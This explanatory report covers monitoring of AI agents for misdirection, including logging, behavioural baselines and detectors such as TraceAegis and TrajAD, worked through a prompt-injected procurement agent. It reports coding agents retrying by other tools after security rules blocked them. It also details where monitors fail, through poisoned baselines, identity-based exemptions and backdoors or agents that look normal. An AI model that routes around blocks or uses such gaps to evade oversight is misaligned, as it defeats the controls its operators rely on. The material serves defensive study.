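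A high ratio can also be misleading. In the procurement fraud, each of the five €9,000 invoices needed only the agent's approval, so every event due could be observed and the ratio was perfect despite the theft. To detect the theft, the monitor would also need a rule that compares the invoices with the original bill.

Sources can also contradict each other. An agent may report that a payment failed while the gateway shows the request went out and the bank confirms receiving it. If the company has decided in advance that the gateway and the bank together are enough evidence, the payment counts as observed and the monitor records the conflict separately. Without such a rule, the payment's status remains unknown. Brömme's paper is conceptual and tests no detector, so it offers no evidence on how low a ratio should trigger an alarm.

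### What recording costs in time and privacy

Recording adds little delay compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call across 1,000 consecutive calls, with 95% taking no more than 14.7 milliseconds. This includes scanning the arguments and checking policy as well as writing a signed record. They tested Aegis, a tool built by members of their own team, and call for independent replication. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand would take up about half a megabyte, excluding the full text of emails and documents, which their design stores separately.

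Privacy is a more serious objection. A full trace of the procurement agent would contain suppliers' emails, bank details and perhaps employees' names, copied into a new place that an intruder could search. Cloudflare's stolen support cases contained access tokens, and agent traces could collect secrets too. Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also require organisations to limit the personal data they hold.

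Nian and colleagues reply that companies should design records better instead of giving them up, and they suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. Redacting sensitive fields can remove the evidence a rule needs. If the company blanks out account numbers, a monitor can't tell that the account on the bill differs from the one on the supplier's record. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that depend on a secret key. The same account number then gives the same hash each time, so the monitor can compare accounts without storing their numbers. Hashing doesn't work for amounts, because a monitor can't add up five hashes to find that the payments total €45,000.

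Retention limits reduce the data at risk. The aiAuthZ system erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries and their hashes, so the hash chain can still be verified. The company could still prove that it allowed a payment on a certain day, but could no longer read the email that led to it. Vispute and Kadam's software deletes records after 14 days by default unless someone marks them to be kept. If an agent had paid the wrong account once a month since its first day, a 14-day record would show at most one of those payments. Shah and Kathrotia would keep any text that feeds an agent's long-term memory for as long as that memory exists, because the text may influence an action months later.

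Written summaries save space and can leave out personal details, but a summary by a language model can omit the instruction that misdirected the agent. It is safer to give most staff the summary and keep the full text encrypted, with access only for investigators. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

Privacy is even harder to protect when recording agents that work by looking at a screen. Their screenshots may show other customers' data beside the invoice, and a keyed hash cannot replace an image that an investigator needs to see. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand recorded steps would take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. They suggest storing only the relevant part of each screen, or removing personal details before archiving the screenshot.

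## Can departure from an agent's past behaviour reveal misdirection?

Once a company has traces of an agent's earlier runs, it can compare each new run with them, as security teams already do with employees' accounts. An insider copying customer files before resigning, or an intruder with a stolen password, passes every permission check, but the account may open files it has never opened before or log in from an unfamiliar country at an unusual hour. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software profiles the normal activity of each account, device, server and application, and raises an alarm when new activity departs from that profile.

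Vendors now offer the same method for agents. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security company Securonix, describes an agent that normally reads a few internal documents and writes summaries for one team. If it suddenly retrieves much more data from unfamiliar places, using tools it rarely calls, he thinks the change may deserve investigation even if every action is permitted. Many security chiefs already group agents with employees. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. This result doesn't show whether a method designed for employees works on agents.

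### From a trace to a score

The security team starts by choosing features, which are quantities a program can calculate from each of the agent's runs. Common choices are the tools the agent calls, how much data it reads, where it sends data and how fast it works. AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends different features for different agents. A team might count a customer-support agent's outgoing emails and its look-ups that cross from one customer's records to another's, or the commands a coding agent runs. AWS warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, but gives no test results.

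Next, a program fits a baseline to a period of normal operation. For a number, the baseline can be an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary. If the procurement agent schedules 40 payments a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a day with 64 payments is three standard deviations above the average. For a category, such as the next tool or the recipient of an email, the baseline can be a table of how often each value occurred.

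The team can fit one baseline per agent or pool several agents that do similar work. Pooling gives a new agent a usable baseline on its first day, but it hides differences within the group. If one of ten procurement agents handles only cleaning contracts, its first payment to a steel supplier will look normal against the pooled baseline.

The program then scores new activity by its distance from the baseline and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misdirected runs but also flags more harmless ones.

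### Scoring the procurement agent

One common score is surprisal, which is −log₂ of the frequency with which a step occurred in the past. A step that occurred half the time scores 1 bit, and each halving of the frequency adds another bit. Suppose the log of the procurement agent, the one that split a €45,000 bill and paid a fraudster, contains 2,000 earlier supplier look-ups:

| Next step after a supplier look-up | Times | Frequency | Surprisal |
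|---|---|---|---|
| Approves an invoice | 1,500 | 75% | 0.42 bits |
| Requests a delivery note | 480 | 24% | 2.06 bits |
| Changes the supplier's bank details | 20 | 1% | 6.64 bits |

A run of ten scored steps might contain one change of bank details and nine steps as unsurprising as an approval. Its mean surprisal is (9 × 0.42 + 6.64) / 10, or 1.04 bits. A harmless run with six approvals and four requests for delivery notes has a slightly higher mean, about 1.1 bits, so any threshold on the mean that flags the first run also flags the second. The maximum surprisal separates them easily, because it is 6.64 bits in the first run and 2.06 in the second.

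The maximum is less useful when a run contains several mildly unusual steps. Four steps that each occur one time in eight score 3 bits each, so the maximum is 3, even though the steps are much more unusual together. Adding the scores would reflect this, but the total also grows with the length of the run. Twenty-five routine approvals add up to 10.4 bits, the same total as the ten-step run with the changed bank account. A running sum can correct for length by subtracting an allowance at each step and resetting to zero whenever it would become negative. With an allowance of 1 bit, a run of routine approvals stays at zero. The bank account change raises the sum to 5.64, and four successive 3-bit steps raise it to 8.

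A step that has never occurred has a frequency of zero, which would make its surprisal infinite. Programs often avoid this by adding one to the count of every possible step. With ten possible next steps, a new one would then score about 11 bits after 2,000 look-ups, but only 4.9 bits after 20, which is less than the older agent's one-in-a-hundred bank change. An agent with a short history therefore can't produce a very high score.

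Even with a long history, the score measures only rarity. The 20 earlier changes of bank details may all have been genuine, and each would score the same 6.64 bits as the fraudulent one. The split bill is harder to detect this way, because an approval of €9,000 scores 0.42 bits however many times the agent repeats it. To detect it, the team would have had to think of a suitable feature before the fraud, such as the number of invoices from one supplier in a day. Scores that cover longer stretches of a workflow can capture some of these patterns.

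### Baselines in a simulated company

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how well baselines work when analysts have little time. He simulated a company of 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, and planted 26 types of attack. The simulation did not include AI agents. Comparing each person, device and service with its own baseline found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale kept only the highest-scoring alarms, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, this method found 7% of the attacks.

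Combining weak signals worked much better, provided that common ones counted for less. Canale gave each person, device or service a risk score from 0 to 1. A new signal raises the risk from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). The weight w is the signal's own score divided by 1 + f/10, where f is how often the same rule fires per day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, and 0.07 if it fires a hundred times. This method found 49% of the attacks within the limit of ten false alarms, while adding up the scores found 2%. The signals came from written rules as well as baselines, so the 49% does not measure baselines alone.

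The system also needs to keep old signals long enough to catch a misdirected sequence that unfolds over a week, but keeping them longer lets harmless oddities accumulate. In the simulation, risk faded with time, and when Canale lengthened its half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

Novelty stops being a useful sign of an attack when harmless new behaviour is common. When 300 new harmless programs appeared each day, detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. An agent that writes a new script for each task could cause the same problem. In real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, logins that paired a user with a machine for the first time set off 32,000 signals a day. Canale's methods detected the testers playing intruders only once within the alarm limit.

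The simulated results are probably optimistic because every system in the simulation kept a log, and 200 people faced about 35 attacks a day, far more than at a real company. Canale also treats the positive results as best cases.

### Harmless agents that look like attackers

A company might apply its existing detection rules to agents without fitting anything new. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, reports which of its rules coding agents triggered on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Most of those rules were written to catch human attackers. By unique machine, 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules involved credential access (attempts to reach stored passwords and keys), and 28.8% involved execution (running suspicious commands or programs). For rules that only record activity, 38.5% of hits were for evading detection and 34.0% were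 for traffic resembling malware's contact with its operator.

In one case, a browser-control add-on used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command to decrypt credentials stored in the browser. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless in context but thought it should still trigger the detection rule. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site using certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. After the rules blocked several attempts over ten minutes, Codex switched to a second Windows tool, and the rules blocked that too. Changing methods after being blocked used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but Sophos now sees harmless agents do it routinely.

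The percentages are shares of rule hits, and Sophos does not say how many machines or agent runs they represent. We can't tell from them how often a coding agent sets off a rule, or what share of the alarms were false. They cover one week of activity on Windows among one vendor's customers, and Sophos calls the analysis a first pass. Sophos also could not confirm the purpose of every action. For example, a rule blocked Cursor, another coding tool, from writing a script to the Windows startup folder, but the analysts did not have the script's contents.

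Since these were fixed rules, the data don't test learned baselines, but they suggest that a company shouldn't use its employees' normal behaviour as the standard for its coding agents. A separate baseline for the agents could also miss attacks. If coding agents regularly decrypt browser credentials, that action will be part of the baseline, and a hijacked agent that steals passwords the same way will get an ordinary score. Sophos proposes adjusting some rules for known harmless agents and leaving others in force because the actions they detect are risky whoever takes them.

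Adjusting a rule for a known agent usually means recognising the agent by name. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes evidence of identity, such as a program's name or publisher, from evidence of behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the connections it opens. If a planted instruction misdirected the agent, an exemption based on identity alone would still apply, because the agent's name and publisher would not have changed.

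### Assumptions that agents break

Behaviour analytics works best when an account has a long, steady history. Employees usually provide one because they keep roughly regular hours and do the same job for months. Hunt lists unusual operating times among the signs to watch, but an agent that starts whenever an email arrives can run at any hour. Time of day remains useful for agents that run on a schedule, such as one that reconciles financial accounts every night.

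Agents also take different steps, even between identical tasks, which makes real departures harder to detect. If an agent averages ten calls per task with a standard deviation of 1, a run of 17 calls is seven standard deviations above the mean and stands out. With a standard deviation of 5, the same run is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is unremarkable.

Some agents don't exist long enough to have a history. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* cites a software company's security chief, who gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it. A company could compare each short-lived agent with a group baseline, but its software would have to carry records over from one session to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security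 Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current frameworks for deploying agents do not meet that requirement.

The agent's behaviour can also change suddenly when its operator replaces the model. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models. Half came from agents with a planted backdoor, a hidden malicious behaviour that a trigger switches on. Sanna described each trace by 51 features, including timing, tool use and data volume, and trained a separate detector for each model. The detectors classified 92.7% of traces correctly on the model they were trained on but only 49.2% on other models, which is about chance. The best result for a detector trained on one model and tested on another was 54.0%, and both of those models were from OpenAI.

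The experiment does not directly measure how an update affects a baseline, because Sanna compared different models, not successive versions of one, and trained his detectors on labelled attacks as well as normal runs. Timing features varied most between models, but each model ran on its own provider's servers, so some of the difference may come from hardware or network delays. The result is still a good reason to retest a baseline after changing models. Sanna recommends retraining every quarter and immediately after a major update.

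New tools cause a similar problem. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that the ranking of their trained detectors reversed once fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data. Detectors that relied on tool names had learned nothing about the new ones. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely removed the reversal. A new prompt could also shift a baseline. If a manager told the procurement agent to check every supplier's bank details twice, one of its counts would double without any misuse.

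### Misuse inside the baseline

As with the outdated supplier list, a baseline includes any error present while the program collected its data. Suppose a faulty configuration made the procurement agent change bank details after one look-up in five during that period. Instead of 6.64 bits, the next wrong change would have a surprisal of 2.3 bits, close to that of an ordinary request for a delivery note.

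A company that keeps updating the baseline faces a slower version of the same problem. Each time an action's frequency doubles, its surprisal falls by one bit. If bank-detail changes rise from 1% of next steps to 2%, 4% and 8% over successive updates, their score falls from 6.64 bits to 3.64. With a threshold of 6 bits, they would stop raising alarms after the first doubling. An attacker can cause this deliberately, which is called poisoning, or it can happen through drift, as the agent's work or configuration gradually changes.

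Freezing the baseline prevents this, but then every legitimate change in the agent's work produces alarms until somebody fits a new baseline. A compromise is to keep an old baseline for comparison and require a person to approve each replacement. In this example, the reviewer would see that bank-detail changes had become eight times as common, even if no single update looked alarming. The reviewer would still need outside evidence, for example from calling the suppliers, to find out whether the changes were genuine.

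Misdirection does not always show up as a departure from an agent's past behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that a dormant backdoor in a model produces no anomaly until its trigger appears. A capable agent might also imitate normal behaviour, according to an expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of ways to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The same expert argued that anomaly detection is still the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before. Other interviewees said it has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where human-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better.

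### Narrower baselines and links to the user

Vendors answer that a baseline should be specific to the agent's work. According to Exabeam's *Why AI agents behave like insiders in the agentic enterprise*, the company's product assesses whether a sequence makes sense "for that agent in that workflow at that time" and shows the result beside the user's activity. For the procurement agent, this could mean one baseline for paying invoices and another for registering suppliers, where a new bank account is routine. Linking the run to the clerk who started it would show whether the clerk had asked for a change of account.

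Published evidence partly supports this reply. In Canale's simulation, every method that stayed within the alarm limit missed large-scale copying that appeared in only one system's log. He then added baselines for each flow of copied data and for each combination of account, database table and hour of day, and found 29 of the 39 cases without extra false alarms. Baselines that didn't account for the hour flagged nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 spikes in data copying. Canale designed the added baselines after seeing what the earlier methods missed, so the gain may be smaller on attacks he hadn't seen.

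He also tested links between accounts, devices and services. At a limit of ten false alarms a day, his system found 81% of the attacks that left evidence in more than one layer of the company's systems when it used the links, and 62% when it did not. For attacks confined to one layer, the difference was only three percentage points. These results support connecting an agent's actions to its user when the evidence is spread over several systems, but the simulated links joined people to devices and software, not to AI agents.

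In tests on agents, Sanna's detectors recovered most of their accuracy, reaching 90.6%, when he trained them on traces from all six models and included the model's name as a feature. Training on all six without the name gave 89.8%, so the wider training data account for nearly all of the gain. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor model, a language model that judges another agent's run, is better at detecting agents that drift from their purpose when it also receives a profile of the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits. That profile describes what the agent should do, so the result supports giving a detector more context, but not the statistical baselines that vendors sell. None of these studies tests a commercial product on a company's own agents.

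Narrower baselines also need more data. If a team divides the 2,000 supplier look-ups among twelve tasks and five roles, each group has about 33 on average. A step that follows 1% of look-ups would be absent from most groups, so the program couldn't distinguish a rare but normal step from a new one. The team can merge similar groups, but that again mixes the behaviour it was trying to separate.

### What companies say about their baselines

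Abnormal AI published a survey in November 2026 on how well companies establish baselines of normal behaviour. The company has a commercial interest in the results, because its *AI Security* product page advertises behavioural baselines for "every user, application, and agent". IT Brew reports that the survey covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. In the survey, 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation, but 46% said they were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 33% gave both answers.

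The two answers can both be true if "baselining" mostly means monitoring people. Help Net Security reports that 76.2% of respondents to the same survey kept baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half kept them for agents. About 72% considered themselves better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, which is harder to reconcile with that gap. Some of their confidence may come from service accounts that behave predictably, such as those that run the same backup every night, although only about half kept baselines for service accounts either.

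About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at baselining agent behaviour, while 46% answered "not at all" and roughly one in seven fell in between. IT Brew separately reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. The survey did not check these self-assessments against detection results, so a company that rated itself extremely effective may have a well-tested baseline or may not have noticed the anomalous runs it missed.

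Patricia Titus, Abnormal AI's field chief information security officer, told IT Brew that many organisations lack a good inventory of their agents, and that current detection tools focus mostly on human behaviour. She recommends giving each agent an owner responsible for defining its normal behaviour. The frequency table does not record why suppliers' bank details changed 20 times, so the procurement agent's owner would need to know the reason.

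## Can a detector learn which sequences of tool calls are normal?

A table of next steps, like the one for the procurement agent's supplier look-ups, covers only two calls at a time. The €45,000 fraud took 17 calls, and every pair of neighbouring calls could also occur in honest work. Several research groups have built detectors that instead compare a whole trace with a model of a proper run. These detectors differ most in the data they need, which often determines whether a company can use them. Their developers tested them mostly on traces made for the purpose. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven such evaluations and found that none varied how common attacks were.

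### Learning a workflow from its traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from an agent's normal runs. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The detector needs only a gateway's ordered record of calls and results, not the agent's instructions or reasoning, which a company that buys an agent from a supplier may never receive.

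One example is a clinic's triage agent. When a patient describes symptoms, the agent fetches a list of standard symptom keywords, passes the matching ones to a tool that recommends departments, and then fetches a visit checklist from each recommended department.

TraceAegis first assigns each tool a level based on the earliest position the tool has held in any past run. Suppose two patients both have ankle pain and psychological distress. For one, the agent fetches the orthopaedics checklist third and the psychiatry checklist fourth, and for the other it reverses them. Each checklist has come third at least once, so both go on level 3, and TraceAegis treats their order as unimportant. The keyword tool always comes first, so it is the only tool on level 1.

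The program then splits each run into units by taking one call from each level. Both runs above produce the same two units: (keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics) and (keywords, recommendation, psychiatry). These units recur even though whole runs vary from patient to patient.

Next, a language model writes down the conditions under which each unit is appropriate. If one past run sent knee pain to orthopaedics and another sent arm pain there, the model merges them into one rule that sends both to orthopaedics. It is instructed to keep conditions that appear in most runs and drop outliers.

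To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and flags it if any unit is new, for instance because the agent called a department before fetching the keywords. If the order is familiar, a language model then checks the run's meaning against the written conditions. Suppose the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The agent has often made the same calls in the same order for patients with earache, so the run passes the order check. The meaning check should flag it, because foot pain is not one of the written conditions for that department. A table of next steps would miss this error, since each step is common after the one before it.

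### How TraceAegis performed

The researchers built test data for the clinic agent and for an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contain new and malicious sequences, produced by improper requests, such as searching for sensitive files, or by instructions planted in tool results. The other half are meant to call tools in a familiar order but with the wrong content. For example, the clinic's recommendation tool might recommend psychiatry for back pain, or a user might have the purchasing agent send a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

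Recall (R) is the share of abnormal traces that a detector flags, and precision (P) is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low. The table gives F1 for five language models, first when each model judges traces by itself and then when it works inside TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
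|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

These scores come from the paper's results table, but its introduction gives the higher score to procurement and the lower one to the clinic. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and a stronger model might gain less from TraceAegis. The paper doesn't say whether the models working alone saw any examples of normal runs. If they did not, some of the gain comes from having more information rather than from the method.

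The DeepSeek-V3 figures are consistent with a test on 300 abnormal and 300 harmless traces per scenario. In that case, there would have been 10 false alarms in the clinic scenario and 21 in the procurement scenario, or false-positive rates of 3.3% and 7%.

In the procurement test, TraceAegis was better at checking order than meaning. It flagged all 150 new sequences with every model, but its results on the 150 wrong-division requests ranged from 130 flagged with DeepSeek-V3 to only 64 with Gemma. On its own, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 84 of these requests. In the clinic test, however, TraceAegis caught slightly more of the wrong-department traces than of the new sequences with four of the five models (148 against 141 with DeepSeek-V3).

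The researchers also repeated the clinic test with parts of the system removed. Without levels and units, F1 with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756, lower than the model scored on its own. The rules written from whole runs were muddled. One mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology but left oncology out of one of its conditions.

Removing the written conditions lowered F1 less, to 0.908. This is odd, because a check on order alone should miss traces whose order is familiar. Recall was still 0.917, so this version must have flagged at least 125 of the 150 wrong-department traces. Either the language model still judged meaning without written conditions, or many of those traces did not have a familiar order. Length may also have helped. The wrong-department traces averaged 6.63 calls, against 4.67 for harmless traces, so a program that only counted calls might have separated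 some of them.

In the last test, at a technology company, the researchers attacked a working agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent gathers context, prepares it, analyses code, tests its findings on running software and writes a report. In one attack, a planted configuration file made it write the report before testing its findings. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3%. This figure is recall, although the researchers call it accuracy, and they give no false-alarm rate. The agent also follows nearly the same steps each time, which made a change of order easier to recognise than it would be in an agent that plans each task afresh.

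### What TraceAegis would make of the €45,000 bill

The car manufacturer's agent does not make payments, so the published tests don't cover the procurement fraud, but we can apply the published procedure to it by hand. If the agent in the procurement example had never changed a supplier's bank details while processing invoices, the fraudulent run would contain new units, and the order check would flag it. However, that agent has made such changes before, and its past runs include invoices with and without them.

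With that history, TraceAegis puts account changes and invoice entries on one level, approvals on the next and payments on the one after. The fraudulent run has six calls on the first level and five on each of the others. TraceAegis then forms units by taking one call from each level, the step that makes it work well in the clinic. Here that gives 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 units, each with a single approval and a single payment of €9,000. The calls in every unit are in a familiar order, and no unit shows that the agent split the bill into five payments.

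The meaning check might still flag the new account number, but legitimate account changes also begin with an email from the supplier. The comparison is also lenient, because two sets of conditions match if at least one item in each is similar, even if other items are extra or missing.

A company could make the fraud easier to detect by having the agent log a phone call to the supplier before each change of account. If TraceAegis learned from those changes as a separate workflow, a change without the call would be a new unit. It would not learn the requirement if those changes were mixed with ordinary invoices. The agent often enters an invoice straight after reading the email, which puts that step on level 2. When a run includes the phone call and the change of account, they come before the invoice is entered. Levels may not fall during a run, so both steps can be no higher than level 2 and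 end up sharing it. TraceAegis then treats their order as unimportant and places them in separate units, so a change of account without a call looks familiar.

A single faulty trace can cause the same loss, for example if the agent once changed the account first and logged the call afterwards. TraceAegis never discards a learned relation between tools, so the company has to remove bad runs before training. TraceAegis also needs a new set of clean traces for each workflow. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists this need for labelled templates for each scenario as a drawback.

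*Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes a similar approach and blocks calls outside the patterns of known legitimate runs. It also records which earlier result supplied each argument. For the procurement run, that record would show that the new account number came from the doctored bill.

### Matching the steps to the task

TraceAegis uses a language model to check meaning, which takes time. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a much smaller network to check whether the steps in a run suit the task and whether they form a sensible sequence.

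In a simpler first approach, Advani used an existing program to convert each step of a run into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and then averaged the embeddings. Standard anomaly detectors applied to these averages reached an F1 of at most 0.69, because a few bad steps barely changed the average. The mean surprisal of a run has the same weakness.

Trajectory Guard, a recurrent autoencoder, instead reads the steps in order. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. A recurrent one reads one step at a time and updates a running summary, here a list of 128 numbers. A separate part of the network converts the task into another 128 numbers, so the program can measure the distance between the task and the steps.

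Training means adjusting the network to reduce a number called the loss. For Trajectory Guard, the loss is the sum of two parts:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The contrastive loss trains the network to place each task close to its own steps and far from the steps of other tasks. For one comparison, it is max(0, d₁ − d₂ + 1), where d₁ is the task's distance to the correct steps and d₂ is its distance to steps from another task. If d₁ is 0.4 and d₂ is 0.9, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero only when the wrong steps are at least 1 further away than the correct ones. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original step embeddings and the network's reconstructions. A network trained only on valid sequences should reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly.

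On a validation set, F1 was 0.92 with the contrastive and reconstruction losses combined, 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone.

The network learned from 5,752 valid pairs of task and steps, with no examples of bad runs. But Advani used bad runs to choose the threshold for an alarm, so a company would need some too. He made them by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into valid runs. In one telecoms task, the agent checks roaming charges and adds international calling, and in the bad version it also searches for new applications to download.

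On held-out tests of the same kind, F1 was 0.88 for steps written in ordinary language and 0.94 for structured tool calls. The bad version of a run was generally longer than the original, so the detector may have recognised some bad runs by their length. Advani also tested it on two outside collections of failed runs, where recall was 0.86 for runs from security tests and 0.92 for runs from multi-agent systems. Those collections contain no good runs, so a program that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1.

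Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a GPU and 161 on a CPU, while the language models that Advani reached over the internet took 557 to 735. However, one of those models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had a higher F1 score than Trajectory Guard on the combined tests (0.95 against 0.92).

Trajectory Guard would probably miss the procurement fraud. Entering, approving and paying invoices are what "Process the week's invoices" calls for, and the steps come in a sensible order. The network receives the task and the steps but not the results, so the fraudster's instruction on the bill would never reach it. It is better suited to catching a run in which the agent suddenly exports a list of employees. The fraud's 17 steps would also make it harder to detect. F1 was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps but 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, because the summary has 128 numbers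 whatever the run's length.

### Damaging good traces to teach a detector

A detector trained only on normal runs has no examples of the errors it is supposed to catch. *AgentGuard* (2026) instead derives rules from reviewed traces in which coding agents went wrong. But few companies have a large collection of reviewed failures, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, created failed traces by introducing errors into good ones.

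They started with traces of completed tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. A program inserted an error at one step of each trace, preferably in the middle, and a language model then wrote the rest of the run as it might have continued. A real agent that misreads a figure goes on to use the wrong figure, so changing one line and keeping the original ending would make the trace contradict itself.

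The researchers introduced three kinds of error. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or calls the wrong tool. In an inefficient run, the agent reaches the right result but takes unnecessary steps, such as going back and forth between two actions. In an unwarranted continuation, the agent keeps going even though the task is impossible or already finished.

Because the program inserted each error, it could label the faulty step automatically. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the error-type label in 96.2% of cases and the position label in 94.5%. The full set contains 63,484 traces, half of them normal.

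The researchers built the detector, TrajAD, by further training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on these examples. It reads the task and, for each step, the agent's stated reasoning, its action and the result. It then labels the run as normal or faulty and, if faulty, gives the number of the first faulty step. TrajAD is meant to check the agent at regular intervals, so that the agent can return to the state just before an error and try again. This may be impossible if the faulty step sent an email or made a payment.

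On held-out traces, TrajAD's F1 averaged over normal and abnormal runs was 81.8%, against 70.4% for the same model without the extra training. Locating the error was much harder. Models could often guess the right step number without identifying what was wrong there, with scores of around 71.5%, so the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it gave the exact step and its description of the error resembled the true one. By this standard, TrajAD was right 53.75% of the time, while none of the untrained models exceeded 10%.

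Using a larger model did not make up for a lack of training on errors. Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 67.9% without that training. Some of TrajAD's learning also carried over to an unfamiliar kind of task. When the researchers left all traces from simulated environments out of the training data, the detector still reached an F1 of 83.1% on them, compared with 83.8% when they were included. But it located only 38.3% of the errors, down from 52.5%. An investigator could therefore trust the detector's alarm more than its identification of the faulty step.

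None of the three errors describes the procurement fraud. The agent finishes its task, every tool call works, and it makes no calls after the work is done. TrajAD might flag the five similar entries as repetition, but it might also flag five genuine bills from one supplier. The fraud also contains two faults, the changed account and the split bill. TrajAD reports only the first faulty step, so an accountant would still have to find the other.

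A company could adapt the method to its own work. For example, it could take good procurement traces, change the account number on a bill, have a language model write the steps a misled agent would take next, and label the step where the agent updates the supplier's record. This requires many good traces and a record of the agent's reasoning, which may be false or unavailable. The detector would also learn only the frauds that somebody had thought to plant.

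### Scoring a run as a bank scores a card payment

Banks have long had to recognise fraud in a series of individually valid transactions. A small purchase in a new country, followed by two large ones within minutes, may prompt a call to the cardholder even if each payment is within the limit. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu et al., 2026) applies this approach to agents. Before each sensitive action, its program calculates 42 features of the run so far and combines them into a risk score.

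The features fall into five groups. Eleven describe the current input, such as its length and any suspicious keywords. Eight summarise the session, including repeated attempts and refused actions. Six cover the proposed tool and whether it fits the request. Another six cover the context, such as whether the agent has just read untrusted content. The last eleven describe the trajectory from one turn to the next, where a turn is an input and the action that follows it.

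Several of the trajectory features come directly from fraud detection. One adds up the risk of the tools used so far and checks whether it keeps rising. A second is the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool. The program also flags an email recipient or file that never appeared in normal runs, much as a bank flags a new device. Another feature counts the turns between the first reading of a sensitive file and a later message to an outsider.

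Yu and colleagues tested the program on four families of attack:

| Family | What the agent does | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Split exfiltration | Reads a sensitive file, then emails it to an outsider | 2 |
| Context laundering | Fetches harmless pages, then reads a sensitive file and sends it out | 4 |
| Privilege drift | Moves step by step from low-risk to high-risk tools | 4 |
| Staged burst | Reads several sensitive files in a row, then sends once | 3 |

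A context laundering run looks like ordinary research until its last two turns. Privilege drift escalates gradually, so it may have no turn that is much riskier than the one before.

Yu and colleagues turned the features into a score with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, here 180. The trees learn from runs labelled good or bad. The team found no public collection of labelled attacks that unfold over several turns, so they generated 12,000 runs from templates.

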